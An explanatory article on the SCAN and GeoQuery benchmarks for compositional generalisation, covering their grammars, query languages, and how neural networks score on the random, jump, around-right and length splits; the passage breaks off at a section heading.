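# The SCAN and GeoQuery benchmarks: what their compositional splits measure and where they fall short

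## The two datasets and the idea of a compositional split

Researchers use the SCAN and GeoQuery datasets to test whether a model can handle new combinations of familiar parts. SCAN pairs simple commands in a small fragment of English with the actions that carry them out, such as "jump twice" with JUMP JUMP. GeoQuery pairs questions about United States geography with database queries that fetch the answers. The model receives the command or question and has to produce the actions or query.

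For such a test, researchers divide the dataset into training examples and test examples. This division is called a split, and in most of machine learning it is random. A compositional split is deliberately made so that the test examples contain combinations that are absent or rare in training, although nearly all the parts of those combinations do occur there. Suppose the training set has "jump", "walk" and "walk twice", while "jump twice" appears only in the test set. A model that has learned the effect of "twice" from "walk twice" can also apply it to "jump". *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (Shaw, Chang and colleagues, 2020) uses much the same example and calls this ability compositional generalisation.

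Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced SCAN in *Generalization without Systematicity* and explained its purpose with an invented verb. A person who learns what "to dax" means will immediately understand "dax twice" or "sing and dax". This is an example of systematicity, the ability to apply a known rule, such as the one for "twice", to any suitable known part, such as "dax", even in new combinations.

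The term "systematicity" comes from an older dispute about whether neural networks could be models of the mind. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also being able to understand "the girl loves John". Someone who had memorised English from an enormous phrase book might understand only one of them, because a phrase book can be learnt one entry at a time. Real speakers can understand both, they argued, because the two sentences consist of the same parts in a different arrangement. They made the same argument about thoughts and concluded that mental representations must also have parts, which the networks of the day did not provide. A network might still implement a symbol-using mind, but then the explanation would lie in the symbols. McLaughlin's *Systematicity redux* (2009) puts this as a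 dilemma, in which a network theory is inadequate if it cannot explain systematicity, and is no alternative to a language of symbols if it explains systematicity by implementing one. Researchers proposed network models in reply, though *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) judged it generally unclear whether they met the challenge. Lake and Baroni took up the behavioural question of whether modern networks do generalise in this way, which an experiment can answer.

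### SCAN

The name stands for a simplified version of the CommAI Navigation tasks, an earlier set of exercises for artificial learners. A program generates all of SCAN's commands from a grammar of five lines, which Lake and Baroni give in their supplement:

```
C → S and S  |  S after S  |  S
S → V twice  |  V thrice  |  V
V → D[1] opposite D[2]  |  D[1] around D[2]  |  D  |  U
D → U left  |  U right  |  turn left  |  turn right
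U → walk  |  look  |  run  |  jump
```

Each capital letter stands for a kind of phrase, and the vertical bar means "or". U is a bare action word, D is an action with a direction, V is any verb phrase, S is a verb phrase with or without a repetition, and C is the whole command. The numbers in square brackets refer to the first and second words of a directed phrase, so that "opposite" or "around" can go between them. If D is "jump left", then D[1] is "jump" and D[2] is "left", so "D[1] opposite D[2]" gives "jump opposite left".

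A second set of rules, the interpretation functions, turns each command into actions. In the table below, double brackets mean "the actions for", *u* is one of the four action words, and *x* is any phrase the rule's word can apply to. The rules for "right" are the same, with RTURN in place of LTURN.

| Phrase | Actions |
|---|---|
| walk, look, run, jump | WALK, LOOK, RUN, JUMP |
| turn left | LTURN |
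| *u* left | LTURN ⟦*u*⟧ |
| turn opposite left | LTURN LTURN |
| *u* opposite left | LTURN LTURN ⟦*u*⟧ |
| turn around left | LTURN, four times |
| *u* around left | LTURN ⟦*u*⟧, four times |
| *x* twice | ⟦*x*⟧ ⟦*x*⟧ |
| *x* thrice | ⟦*x*⟧ ⟦*x*⟧ ⟦*x*⟧ |
| *x₁* and *x₂* | ⟦*x₁*⟧ ⟦*x₂*⟧ |
| *x₁* after *x₂* | ⟦*x₂*⟧ ⟦*x₁*⟧ |

In the command "jump opposite left after walk twice", the word "after" joins two phrases and puts the actions of the second phrase first. "Walk twice" gives WALK WALK. The grammar attaches "twice" to a single verb phrase, so the jump is not repeated. "Jump opposite left" gives two left turns followed by a jump. The full command therefore becomes WALK WALK LTURN LTURN JUMP. A model that translated word by word from left to right would get it wrong, since the jump comes first in the command and last in the actions.

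In SCAN, the rules for words such as "twice" and "and" are the same whatever phrases they combine with. Anyone who knows the rules can work out the one correct answer to any command, familiar or not, which makes SCAN well suited to studying systematicity. Its vocabulary has only 13 input words and 6 output actions.

The size of the dataset follows from the grammar. Line D yields ten phrases: four action words times two directions, plus "turn left" and "turn right". Each of the ten has a version with "opposite" and a version with "around", which makes thirty, and the four bare action words bring the total to 34 verb phrases. Each verb phrase can stand alone or take "twice" or "thrice", so there are 34 × 3 = 102 phrases of type S. A command is either one of these or a pair of them joined by "and" or "after":

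102 + 2 × 102² = 102 + 20,808 = 20,910

The count stops there because the grammar has no recursion, which means "and" cannot join three phrases. All but 102 of the commands, more than 99 per cent, are pairs of phrases, which matters a good deal for what a random split can show.

### GeoQuery

GeoQuery is two decades older than SCAN and has a practical origin. In *Learning to Parse Database Queries Using Inductive Logic Programming*, Zelle and Mooney (1996) used it to train CHILL, a program that learned from example sentences and their queries how to turn new sentences into queries a database could run. CHILL's parsers outperformed an existing hand-written one. According to the dataset's home page, UT Austin's *Welcome to Geoquery!*, the database holds about 800 facts and the original collection has 880 questions with their queries. MacCartney notes in an online notebook that GeoQuery became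 a standard test of semantic parsing, the translation of ordinary language into a formal language.

The main difference between GeoQuery and SCAN is that people wrote GeoQuery's questions, so the wording varies, while SCAN has one fixed wording for each instruction. When Shaw and colleagues used a program to extract translation rules from GeoQuery, one rule equated "towns" with cities and another handled the phrase "have … running through them". A model can therefore fail on GeoQuery because it misinterprets the English, which is hardly a problem with SCAN's 13 words.

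The questions do have compositional structure, though. One example in *Generating Data for Symbolic Language with Large Language Models* (2023) is "what is the longest river in the smallest state in the usa?" The question nests one superlative inside another, and either could appear alone in a simpler question.

The target side of the dataset exists in several query languages. Zelle and Mooney's was a form of Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Meaning Representations in Neural Semantic Parsing*, trace the others: in 2003 a group of researchers added SQL, the common language of commercial databases, and in 2005 others added lambda calculus and FunQL, a language of nested functions. FunQL is the target in most of the compositional splits. Here is a request for the largest city in Louisiana in three of the four:

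```
Prolog   answer(A, largest(A, (city(A), loc(A, B),
                 const(B, stateid(louisiana)))))

FunQL    answer(largest(city(loc_2(stateid(louisiana)))))

SQL      SELECT city_name FROM city
         WHERE state_name = 'louisiana' AND population =
           (SELECT MAX(population) FROM city
            WHERE state_name = 'louisiana')
```

The Prolog query comes from *XSemPLR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that includes GeoQuery in eight natural languages. The FunQL query follows the grammar that Guo and colleagues print, and the SQL query is a simplified version of their query for Arizona.

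The three queries return the same city but find it in different ways. The Prolog query uses variables. It requires that A is a city, A is in B, and B is Louisiana, then selects the largest A that fits. FunQL has no variables, and each of its functions takes a set of things and returns another set. Read from the inside out, the FunQL query starts with Louisiana, finds the places located in it, keeps the cities, and picks the largest. In SQL, an inner query finds the highest population of any city in the state, and an outer query finds the name of the city with that population. The SQL query has to name Louisiana twice, although the question names it once, and nothing in it corresponds directly to the word "largest". The parts of the FunQL query correspond much more closely to the parts of the question, so it is easier to identify which combinations a FunQL query contains.

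GeoQuery is small and repetitive. Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*, counted 877 questions in the SQL version. (Totals vary slightly between versions; Zhang and colleagues have 874 because they drop three questions that lack a FunQL query.) Replacing specific names such as "louisiana" with placeholders leaves only 246 different queries, called query templates, with an average of 3.6 questions each. Blanking out the names of tables and fields as well, so that a request for the rivers of Florida looks the same as a request for the cities of Alabama, leaves 98 query patterns. A single pattern accounts for 327 of the questions, or 37%.

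### Models, scoring and the random split

Most of the models that researchers have tried on the two datasets are sequence-to-sequence models, neural networks that read one string of symbols and write another. The version that Lake and Baroni used has two halves. The first, the encoder, takes in the command one word at a time. At each step *t* it computes a new list of numbers, the hidden state, from the previous hidden state and the current word:

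*h*ₜ = *f*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *w*ₜ)

After the last word, the hidden state has to represent the entire command. It passes to the second half, the decoder, which produces one action at a time. At each step, the decoder updates its own state using its previous state and the action it just produced, and it stops when it produces an end symbol. During training, an algorithm compares the output with the correct actions and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error. Some versions add attention, which gives the decoder access to the encoder's state at every word instead of only the last one.

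This design has no built-in rule for "twice". The network's handling of the word comes entirely from examples, so its behaviour on new combinations is an open question. The same design works for GeoQuery, with the question as input and the query as output. Many GeoQuery systems also have a copying mechanism, which lets the decoder copy a name from the question instead of generating it.

Researchers usually score outputs by exact match, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a token-by-token string comparison. An output is correct only if it is identical to the reference, so a single wrong action makes a SCAN answer wrong, even when the command requires as many as 48 actions. This is strict but fair on SCAN, since every command has exactly one correct sequence. On GeoQuery, two different queries can fetch the same answer, so some researchers also run the queries and compare the results, a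 measure that Guo and colleagues call execution match.

Lake and Baroni began with a random split, the baseline for everything that came later. They put 80 per cent of the commands in the training set and the other 20 per cent in the test set. One test command was "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice". The training set lacked this command but contained each half of it in other commands, 83 times each by their count. They tried 180 configurations of recurrent network, which varied in type, size and use of attention. They trained each network for 100,000 presentations and repeated every configuration five times with different starting weights.

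The best configuration, an LSTM, got 99.8 per cent of the test commands right. An LSTM is a recurrent network with gates that control what the hidden state keeps and discards. The best simple recurrent network, an older type without gates, stayed below 1.5 per cent and did equally badly on the commands it had trained on. Lake and Baroni then took the network that had done best across all their experiments and retrained it on far fewer distinct commands, keeping the total number of training presentations the same.

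| Share of commands in training | Approximate number | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 210 | about 5% |
| 2% | 420 | about 54% |
| 4% | 840 | about 93% |
| 80% | 16,700 | 99.7% |

After training on 4 per cent of the commands, the network handled nearly all of the other 96 per cent, so it cannot simply have memorised whole commands. Lake and Baroni stress that this is an important positive result, but it does not settle the question of systematicity because of the arithmetic of the dataset.

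Nearly every command is a pair of phrases from a list of 102. A random sample of 210 commands contains roughly 420 phrases, so each phrase turns up about four times on average. Lake and Baroni checked this for the commands without a conjunction. In the 2 per cent split, every such phrase in the test also occurred in training, eight times on average. In the 1 per cent split, all but one did, and the average was four. The test therefore consists almost entirely of familiar phrases, placed in new combinations on either side of "and" or "after".

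Now imagine a learner that has a phrase book with 102 entries and knows two further facts, that "and" keeps the order of its phrases and "after" reverses it. Provided all 102 phrases occur in training, this learner would get full marks on the random split. It would have no idea that "twice" means doing something two times. "Jump twice" and "walk twice" would be separate entries in its book, with no more connection between them than Fodor and Pylyshyn saw between understanding "rabbit" and understanding "tree". Faced with "dax twice", it would have nothing to look up. A learner that had mastered all of SCAN's rules would also get full marks, and the score would not distinguish the two. (The phrase-book learner does combine things, of course, but only at the topmost joint of the command.)

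The low score in the first row of the table suggests that the network did not learn the rules. Its 210 training commands contained nearly all the phrases, mostly inside longer commands, and a learner that extracted the rules should have needed little more, but the network still failed on about 95 per cent of the test. However, with 100,000 presentations of 210 commands, the network saw each one nearly 500 times. This encourages memorisation, so the failure may be due as much to the training regime as to any general inability to find rules.

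GeoQuery's ordinary split has the same weakness. The standard division puts 600 questions in training and 280 in the test, and by 2020 the best systems in Guo and colleagues' survey scored 90.4 per cent by exact match with lambda calculus and 89.6 per cent by execution match with Prolog. Because each query template has several questions, many test questions need a query that the training set already contains with a different name filled in. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues argue that a score on such a split mainly measures how well a system handles different wordings of queries it has already met. Handling them is difficult, and worth measuring in a system meant for the public, but the split only partly tests whether the system can compose a new query.

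A compositional split tests whether a model has learned rules rather than memorized phrases. The training set leaves out examples that a model relying on memorization would need, such as combinations containing a particular word, the longest outputs, whole query templates, or the combinations that make the training and test sets least alike. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) summarizes Lake and Baroni's finding that networks with almost perfect results on the random split did very poorly when the test required longer action sequences or new uses of a word they had seen only in isolation.

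## New words in known phrases, and known words in new phrases: SCAN's jump, turn-left and around-right splits

In Lake and Baroni's closest imitation of the "dax" example, the verb "jump" appears in training only as a bare command. The test set is every longer command that contains "jump", such as "jump twice" or "run thrice after jump opposite left".

### The jump and turn-left splits

The size of the jump split follows from the grammar. Seven of SCAN's 34 verb phrases contain "jump": the verb alone, and the verb followed by "left", "right", "opposite left", "opposite right", "around left" or "around right". The other 27 can each stand alone or take "twice" or "thrice", which makes 81 phrases without "jump". The training set has every command that these phrases can form, singly or in pairs, and the one command "jump":

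81 + 2 × 81² + 1 = 13,204

That leaves 7,706 of the 20,910 commands for testing. *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2022) gives the same two figures.

If each training command appeared equally often, "jump" would be rare, so Lake and Baroni repeated it until it made up about 10 per cent of all training presentations. The dataset they released includes the repetitions. It has 14,670 training examples, of which, by subtraction, 1,467 must be "jump". Lake and Baroni report that their networks did consistently worse without the repetition. Patel and colleagues, working with newer networks, removed the copies because they did not help significantly.

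The turn-left split treats the command "turn left" in the same way, including the repetition. Only one of the 34 verb phrases contains "turn left" as adjacent words. "Turn opposite left" and "turn around left" do not, so they stay in training. The other 33 verb phrases give 99 phrases, so the training set has 99 + 2 × 99² + 1 = 19,702 different commands and the test set has 1,208. Lake and Baroni saw no need to test the other primitives (SCAN's commands for a single basic action), since "turn right" occurs in exactly the same combinations as "turn left", and "walk", "run" and "look" occur in the same ones as "jump".

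The two tests differ both in size and in how many phrases are missing from training. The phrase-book learner imagined earlier would lack only two entries on the turn-left split, "turn left twice" and "turn left thrice", but twenty on the jump split.

The results differed much more than that. In the conference version of their paper (2018), Lake and Baroni's best scores were 90.3 per cent on turn-left and 1.2 per cent on jump. The network with the best results across all their experiments scored 90.0 per cent on turn-left and 0.08 per cent on jump. In a typical run, it answered two of the 7,706 jump commands correctly, "jump and run opposite right" and "jump and walk around left thrice". Both begin with a bare "jump" and continue with a phrase that appeared in training.

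Lake and Baroni's explanation concerns the actions the decoder is trained to output. In the turn-left split, LTURN appears in many training answers, such as the one for "walk left and jump left", so the decoder gets plenty of training in placing it among other actions. In the jump split, JUMP appears only as the complete answer to "jump". That command made up 10 per cent of the 100,000 training presentations, so the decoder was trained about 10,000 times to produce JUMP and then stop, and never to put JUMP before or after another action.

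Patel and colleagues tested this explanation directly. They kept the jump split as it was but changed the meaning of "jump" to WALK, in training and test alike. The input word was still one that the network had met only in isolation, but the action was now a familiar one. They used a Transformer, a type of network that has no recurrent state and relates the words of a command to one another through attention alone. It scored almost perfectly. Much of the difficulty of the jump split therefore comes from an unfamiliar action, and not only from an unfamiliar word. (The change also makes "jump" a synonym of "walk", which probably encourages the network to represent the two words alike.)

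The network's internal representations fit this account. Lake and Baroni compared the encoder's final hidden states for various commands by cosine similarity, which is 1 for states that point the same way and about 0 for unrelated ones. The nearest neighbours of "run" were "look" at 0.73 and "walk" at 0.65. The nearest neighbour of "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. "Run twice" was close to "look twice" (0.72), while the command closest to "jump twice" was "walk and walk", at 0.19. The network had stored "jump" far from the other verbs, so what it had learned about "walk twice" did not carry over to "jump twice".

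The high score on turn-left is not clear evidence of a rule either. In the typical run, the network made 45 mistakes, all on pairs of phrases in which one phrase was "turn left" or "turn left thrice". It could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". It is hard to imagine a person understanding the longer command but not the shorter one. Which split is harder also depends on the model. Models pretrained on large amounts of ordinary text have done better on jump than on turn-left.

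### Does the training set show that "jump" is a verb?

A common objection to the jump split is that nothing in its training set shows that "jump" is the same kind of word as "walk". Lake and Baroni raised this possibility themselves. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, state that the training data contain no evidence that "jump" is a verb. Russin, Jo and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics*, write that it "would not be irrational" to consider "jump twice" an invalid sentence. Baroni acknowledges in *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) that a learner could reasonably refuse to extend "jump" to new contexts.

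The statistics of the split support the objection. SCAN has 7,707 commands containing "jump", and only one is the bare verb. A learner that treated its training set as a fair sample of the language would have seen "jump" thousands of times, always alone, and would have good reason to think that it does not combine with other words. Some English words do behave this way, such as "hello", which is a complete utterance but does not take modifiers like "around left".

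However, the training set does contain indirect evidence that "jump" can be combined, because the only other one-word commands, "walk", "look" and "run", all combine with everything. The network must also answer "jump twice" whether or not it is a proper sentence, and JUMP JUMP is the only sensible guess. Even "say hello around left" could be read as an instruction to someone turning on the spot. The objection explains why a network might never have learned to combine "jump" with anything, but it does not offer an equally reasonable alternative interpretation of "jump twice".

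The objection can also be tested by adding a few longer "jump" commands to the training set. If the network only lacked evidence that "jump" is a verb, a very small number should be enough, since a single command such as "jump around left thrice" shows that "jump" can take a direction, "around" and a repetition. Lake and Baroni ran this experiment, and Bastings and colleagues repeated it with other networks. The versions of Lake and Baroni's paper differ because the February 2018 version used the network that was best across all experiments, while the conference version used the one that was best on the jump split.

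| "Jump" commands added | Lake and Baroni, February 2018 | Lake and Baroni, conference version | Bastings and colleagues, GRU with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | not stated | 58.2% |
| 2 | 0.1% | not stated | 67.8% |
| 4 | 4.1% | not stated | 80.3% |
| 8 | 15.3% | 38.3% | 88.0% |
| 16 | 70.2% | 77.8% | 98.3% |
| 32 | 89.9% | 88.4% | 99.6% |

A GRU is a recurrent network with gates, similar to an LSTM. (The February figures for one and two commands come from Bastings and colleagues' table, which reprints the series.) Lake and Baroni conclude that a lack of evidence cannot be the main problem, because their network still failed on most of the test after eight examples. The network did learn to generalise, but gradually, and they would expect a learner that uses rules to do so all at once.

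Bastings and colleagues' figures weaken that conclusion. Their GRU scored 12.5 per cent with no added commands and 58.2 per cent with one, so for this network the missing evidence was a large part of the problem. The second figure is an average, with a standard deviation of 12 points between runs. After four added commands the network still got about a fifth of the test wrong, so its progress was not all-or-nothing. The two studies differed mainly in training. Lake and Baroni trained every network for a fixed 100,000 presentations, while Bastings and colleagues set aside a tenth of the training commands and used the network's performance on them to decide when to stop. With eight added commands, the three experiments gave 15, 38 and 88 per cent. A low score on the jump split can therefore reflect the choice of network and training procedure as much as any general limit on what neural networks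 can learn.

A network's design can also supply the assumption that the training set leaves open. Russin and colleagues built a network with two streams. One stream represents each word without information about its neighbours, and the actions come from this stream alone. The other stream processes the words in order and selects which one to translate at each output step. It represents each word using only the words on either side, so "jump" in "jump twice" gets the same representation as "walk" in "walk twice". After learning from "walk twice" to translate the first word twice, the network can do the same for "jump twice".

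This network had a median score of 91.0 per cent on the jump split over 25 runs, and 99.9 per cent on turn-left. The jump score fell when the researchers let information about word order into the word-meaning stream, which supports their view that keeping the two apart was responsible for the high score. But the mean jump score was only 78.4 per cent, so some runs must have scored far lower, despite using the same design and data. A high score by this network also means something different from one by an ordinary network, because its designers built in the assumption that a word's role in a sentence does not depend on which word it is.

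### Familiar words in a new combination: the around-right split

In *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), Loula and SCAN's creators, Lake and Baroni, argue that the original "jump" split tests how quickly a network can learn a useful representation of a new word more than it tests compositionality. *Compositionality decomposed* describes this as the authors criticising their own findings. To avoid the problem with "jump", the new test uses only words that appear in training many times and in many combinations, and holds out one particular combination of them.

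Loula and colleagues' method relies on SCAN templates, phrase patterns with an open slot for the verb. For example, the slot in "[Verb] around right" can be filled with "walk", "look", "run" or "jump". They made four splits and tested the LSTM that had performed best overall in Lake and Baroni's experiments. Each accuracy in the table is an average over five runs, followed by the standard deviation.

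| Left out of training | Related commands that stay in training | Accuracy | Test commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| "jump around right" | "jump around left", "walk around right" | 98.43% ± 0.54 | 1,173 |
| [verb] right | "jump left", "walk around right" | 23.49% ± 8.09 | 4,476 |
| [verb] opposite right | "jump opposite left", "walk right" | 47.62% ± 17.72 | 4,476 |
| [verb] around right | "jump around left", "walk right" | 2.46% ± 2.68 | 4,476 |

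The training set for SCAN's around-right split has 15,225 commands. The words "around" and "right" are both common in these commands, but the phrase "around right" never appears.

The main result is the contrast between the first and last rows. A network trained on "walk around right", "run around right" and "look around right" makes almost no errors on "jump around right". A network trained without "around right" for any verb almost always fails on it, although its training data includes "around left", "right" and all the verbs. The network can put a familiar verb into a familiar template, but it cannot build the template from "around" and "right".

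The result for "[verb] right" is surprising at first, because "walk right" is shorter and simpler than "walk around right", which was in the training set. It is probably explained partly by the removal of "turn right" from the data. SCAN has separate rules for "turn", and Loula and colleagues report all their results with the matching "turn" command removed from both training and test, which they found raised accuracy. Without "turn right", every "right" in the training set comes straight after "opposite" or "around", so the network would have to infer what "right" does by itself from longer phrases. This is harder than the condition's name suggests, though a learner could do it by comparing "walk around left", "walk around right" and "walk left".

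"Opposite right" and "around right" are the same kind of problem, but the score is 48 per cent on the first and 2 per cent on the second. The answer to "walk opposite right" has three actions, and the answer to "walk around right" has eight. Loula and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of keeping count adds to that of combining the words. A very low score on the around-right split may therefore partly reflect the answer's length.

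Loula and colleagues ran two further experiments to measure how much help the network needed with commands containing "jump around right". In the first, they varied how many other verbs appeared with "around right" in training, from none to three. One verb was enough for nearly perfect scores, but it added about 1,100 training commands. In the second experiment, they therefore added commands with "look around right" a few at a time. Accuracy reached about 70 per cent with 64 commands and peaked at 512. Those 64 commands contain only three different phrases with "look around right", which appears alone or with "twice" or "thrice". The network needed training on these phrases dozens of times, in different commands, before it could reliably replace "look" with "jump". Loula and colleagues take this as a sign that it was accumulating evidence about particular cases and had not learned the general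 rule.

Later networks have done better on the around-right split without mastering it. Dessì and Baroni (2019), in *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs*, tested a convolutional network, which processes short windows of neighbouring words instead of reading one word after another. Katrapati and Shrivastava (2025), in *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?*, used a program to find recurring patterns in the training commands, such as "_ around _ twice", and replace the words in the gaps with numbered placeholders. A Transformer learned from these patterns, and the program put the words back afterwards.

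| Network | Jump | Around-right |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM (Lake and Baroni; Loula and colleagues) | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| GRU with attention (Bastings and colleagues) | 12.5% | not tested |
| Transformer with placeholders (Katrapati and Shrivastava) | 47.8% | about 20% |
| Convolutional network (Dessì and Baroni) | 69.2% | 56.7% |
| Network with two streams (Russin and colleagues) | 91.0% (median) | not tested |

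Placeholders remove most of the difficulty of a new verb, since "jump twice" and "walk twice" become the same pattern. Even with placeholders, the Transformer got about half of the jump test and four fifths of the around-right test wrong. Katrapati and Shrivastava attribute some of the errors to "turn", which fits the same patterns as the other verbs but gives different actions.

### Whether "right" must behave like "left"

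Baroni presents the around-right split as a control for the objection about "jump", because the training set contains many examples of both "around" and "right". To solve it, the network has to learn that "left" and "right" are mirror images. "Walk left" and "walk right" differ only in the direction of the turn, as do "turn left" and "turn right", and "walk opposite left" and "walk opposite right". Since "walk around left" means four left turns with a step after each, "walk around right" should mean the same with right turns.

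But a version of the objection about "jump" applies here too. The grammar implies that "around left" occurs in 4,785 of the 15,225 training commands and "around right" in none, so a learner might conclude that "around" does not go with "right". Real languages have gaps like this. For example, English speakers say "upside down" but not "downside up".

A simple rule fits every training command but gives the wrong answers in the test. Since "around" only occurs with left turns in training, it could mean "turn left and act, four times", whatever direction word follows. The argument against this rule is an analogy with "opposite", which appears in the same position and does depend on the direction word. Most people would find the analogy convincing, but it only makes the rule unlikely, and the training data do not prove it wrong.

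In 2019, Geiger and colleagues proposed a strict standard for such cases, under which a test is fair if the training set includes each operation applied to every kind of input used with it in the test. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, agree that meeting this standard makes a test fair. They reject it as a requirement because people easily understand sentences with structures they have never met before. By this standard, the around-right split is fair if "left" and "right" count as the same kind of input, but whether a learner should treat them that way is disputed.

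The networks' mistakes are more informative here than their scores, and suggest that the networks had no consistent rule for the new combinations, even where they often gave the right answer. The mistakes do not fit a reasonable alternative reading of the training data, such as the "always turn left" rule. A learner with that rule would answer "walk around right" with four left turns every time. Loula and colleagues' LSTM carried out "jump right after walk around right" correctly, but for "walk around right" alone it turned left once and right three times. Dessì and Baroni's convolutional network carried out "run around right" correctly but stopped too early on "walk around right". On the jump split, it carried out "jump left after walk" correctly but omitted the jump in "jump left after run". Its errors were spread fairly evenly over the words of the commands, so it had not simply missed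 one rule, such as the one for "thrice".

### What happens when training has more variety

SCAN gives a network only three verbs from which to learn what verbs do. Patel and colleagues asked whether this was why networks failed on "jump". They invented new verbs, such as "swim" and "clap", each with its own action and the same grammar as "walk". They removed original commands to keep the training set from growing. "Jump" still appeared once, by itself, and the test set stayed the same.

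Both LSTMs and Transformers scored higher as the number of verbs increased, eventually reaching nearly perfect scores. With enough verbs, a Transformer did well with only about 2,000 training commands, less than a fifth of the original number. The result also held for several isolated verbs at once. Patel and colleagues trained Transformers with 100 ordinary verbs and ten that appeared only in isolation, and the best one scored 94.5 per cent on 77,060 test commands.

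Patel and colleagues found that the distance between the networks' representation of "jump" and those of the other verbs shrank as the number of verbs grew. In Lake and Baroni's network, by contrast, "jump" was far from everything else. A plausible reason for the shrinking distance is that a network can treat three verbs as separate cases, while a hundred verbs with the same behaviour make it worthwhile to represent what they have in common. The extra verbs also strengthen the case for treating "jump" as a verb, because 100 of the 101 one-word commands are then known to combine with other words, compared with three of four in the original split.

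The new verbs helped only if the network saw them in use. In one version, Patel and colleagues used a tenth of the new verbs in 500 longer commands each, another 30 per cent in ten each, and the rest in one each. The networks then performed poorly, although the vocabulary was as varied as before. A less uneven distribution did little harm.

Another experiment replaced the bare command "jump" with a single longer one, such as "jump twice" or "jump thrice and look", so a learner would have to work out the meaning of "jump" from its use, as children often do with new words. The networks scored close to zero with SCAN's three ordinary verbs but were nearly perfect with 100 verbs.

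Patel and colleagues also tested whether a network could keep what it had learned from many verbs. They trained a Transformer on 50 verbs and then on the original jump split. The network did very poorly on the test when the second round of training could change all of it. It was nearly perfect when they froze everything except the parts that represent individual words and actions. The frozen network already had a general way of handling verbs and only had to learn to represent "jump" as one of them. Ordinary training on the jump split evidently destroyed this ability, so the split's training data can lead a network away from the general rule as well as fail to teach it.

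With few verbs, larger Transformers also did worse than smaller ones, although all were nearly perfect on the random split. Patel and colleagues suggest that a large network can memorise such a small training set. Scores also varied widely between runs with few verbs, and less with many.

Patel and colleagues conclude that earlier work underestimated ordinary networks. Their results show that these networks can apply what they know to a new verb, and that SCAN's three verbs are an unusually poor basis for learning to do so. But the original finding still shows that the networks need a lot of evidence to generalise this way. People can generalise from much less in experiments with similar invented languages.

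Moisio and colleagues extended the question from new words to new phrase patterns in September 2026. Their hypothesis is that a network generalises to a new item if it has seen many different items of the same type, whether the items are words or patterns. They call the number of different items the type diversity. To test this, they made 120 versions of SCAN, which varied three types independently:

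| Type | Number of items added | Item held out for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs | 0, 10, 30, 60 or 90 | "jump" |
| Patterns of a verb and a direction, like "opposite" | 0, 1, 10, 30, 60 or 90 | "opposite" |
| Patterns that reorder or repeat three phrases | 0, 4, 8 or 16 | one such pattern |

The added patterns use made-up words, such as "avaa" in "walk avaa left", which means turn left, walk, turn left, turn left. The training set contained each held-out item in one simple command, such as "walk opposite right", and the test set used it in longer commands. The versions were roughly equal in size, except the one with no added patterns, which was smaller. Moisio and colleagues trained 14 Transformers on each version, with different starting weights and about a million parameters each.

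For all three types, accuracy rose from around 0 to 3 per cent with little variety of the relevant type to between 60 and 90 per cent with much variety. New patterns were not noticeably harder than new verbs. Earlier studies had found that Transformers handle new words much better than new structures. Moisio and colleagues argue that those studies used datasets with many words and few structures, and so mistook an effect of the data for a limit of the network.

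Adding verb-and-direction patterns had a smaller and less consistent effect than adding verbs. Adding 90 patterns raised accuracy on "jump" from 3 to 14 per cent when the training set had 10 added verbs, but lowered it from 93 to 76 per cent when the set had 90 added verbs. The researchers attribute this to the fixed size of the training set, in which more patterns leave fewer examples of each item.

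Moisio and colleagues used only Transformers, with one set of training choices, and their results varied a great deal between runs. Accuracy also levelled off below 100 per cent, so variety did not make the network as reliable as a rule would be. Their experiments do not cover the around-right split itself, because the network had seen one example of "opposite right" before the test, while the around-right split gives no example of "around right". SCAN has two direction words, so with "around right" held out, the network sees "around" with only one of them. If type diversity is the explanation, more direction words should help, but the 120 versions add only verbs and patterns.

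## Longer outputs than any seen in training: the length splits

The jump and around-right tests use new combinations, but many of the commands are short. A command can also be difficult because it needs a longer output than any in training. Productivity is the ability to use known rules to build or understand expressions longer than any seen before. It differs from systematicity because a learner might apply "twice" correctly to every verb it knows and still make mistakes on a long command. Researchers test productivity with a length split, which puts examples with short outputs in the training set and those with long outputs in the test set.

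### SCAN's length split

Lake and Baroni put the 16,990 commands that need up to 22 actions in the training set and the other 3,920, which need between 24 and 48, in the test set. No SCAN command needs exactly 23. They split the commands by number of actions because the commands themselves vary much less in length, from one to nine words.

A short command can require a long output. "Jump around left thrice" has four words but requires 24 actions, because it repeats the eight actions of "jump around left" three times. "Turn opposite left twice and turn opposite right twice" has nine words and requires only eight actions.

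This arithmetic means that the split tests unseen phrases as well as length. Any phrase of the form "[verb] around [direction] thrice" takes 24 actions, so no training command contains one. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (Newman, Hewitt and colleagues, 2020) points this out and estimates that such phrases occur in about 80 per cent of the test. The grammar allows eight of them, and exactly 3,144 of the 3,920 test commands contain at least one. The other 776 commands each join two phrases that occur in training but together take more actions than any training command, such as "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice", which takes 25. The phrase-book learner imagined earlier would have learned 94 of SCAN's 102 phrases and would score 776 / 3,920, or 19.8 per cent.

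Lake and Baroni's best network on SCAN's length split, a small GRU with attention, averaged 20.8 per cent. The LSTM that did best across all their experiments scored 13.8 per cent. Nearly all the LSTM's successes were on the shortest outputs in the test, and all were on commands of eight or nine words, the longest in SCAN. In training, outputs of 20 or more actions always belong to commands of that length, so the LSTM succeeded only where a test command closely resembled the training examples.

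Lake and Baroni were struck by how sharply accuracy dropped between 25 and 26 actions. The phrases missing from training probably explain much of the drop. Many of the commands with 24 or 25 actions are pairs of familiar phrases, but every 26-action command combines a phrase of 24 actions with one of two, and so contains a phrase that is not in the training set.

### Knowing what to do and knowing when to stop

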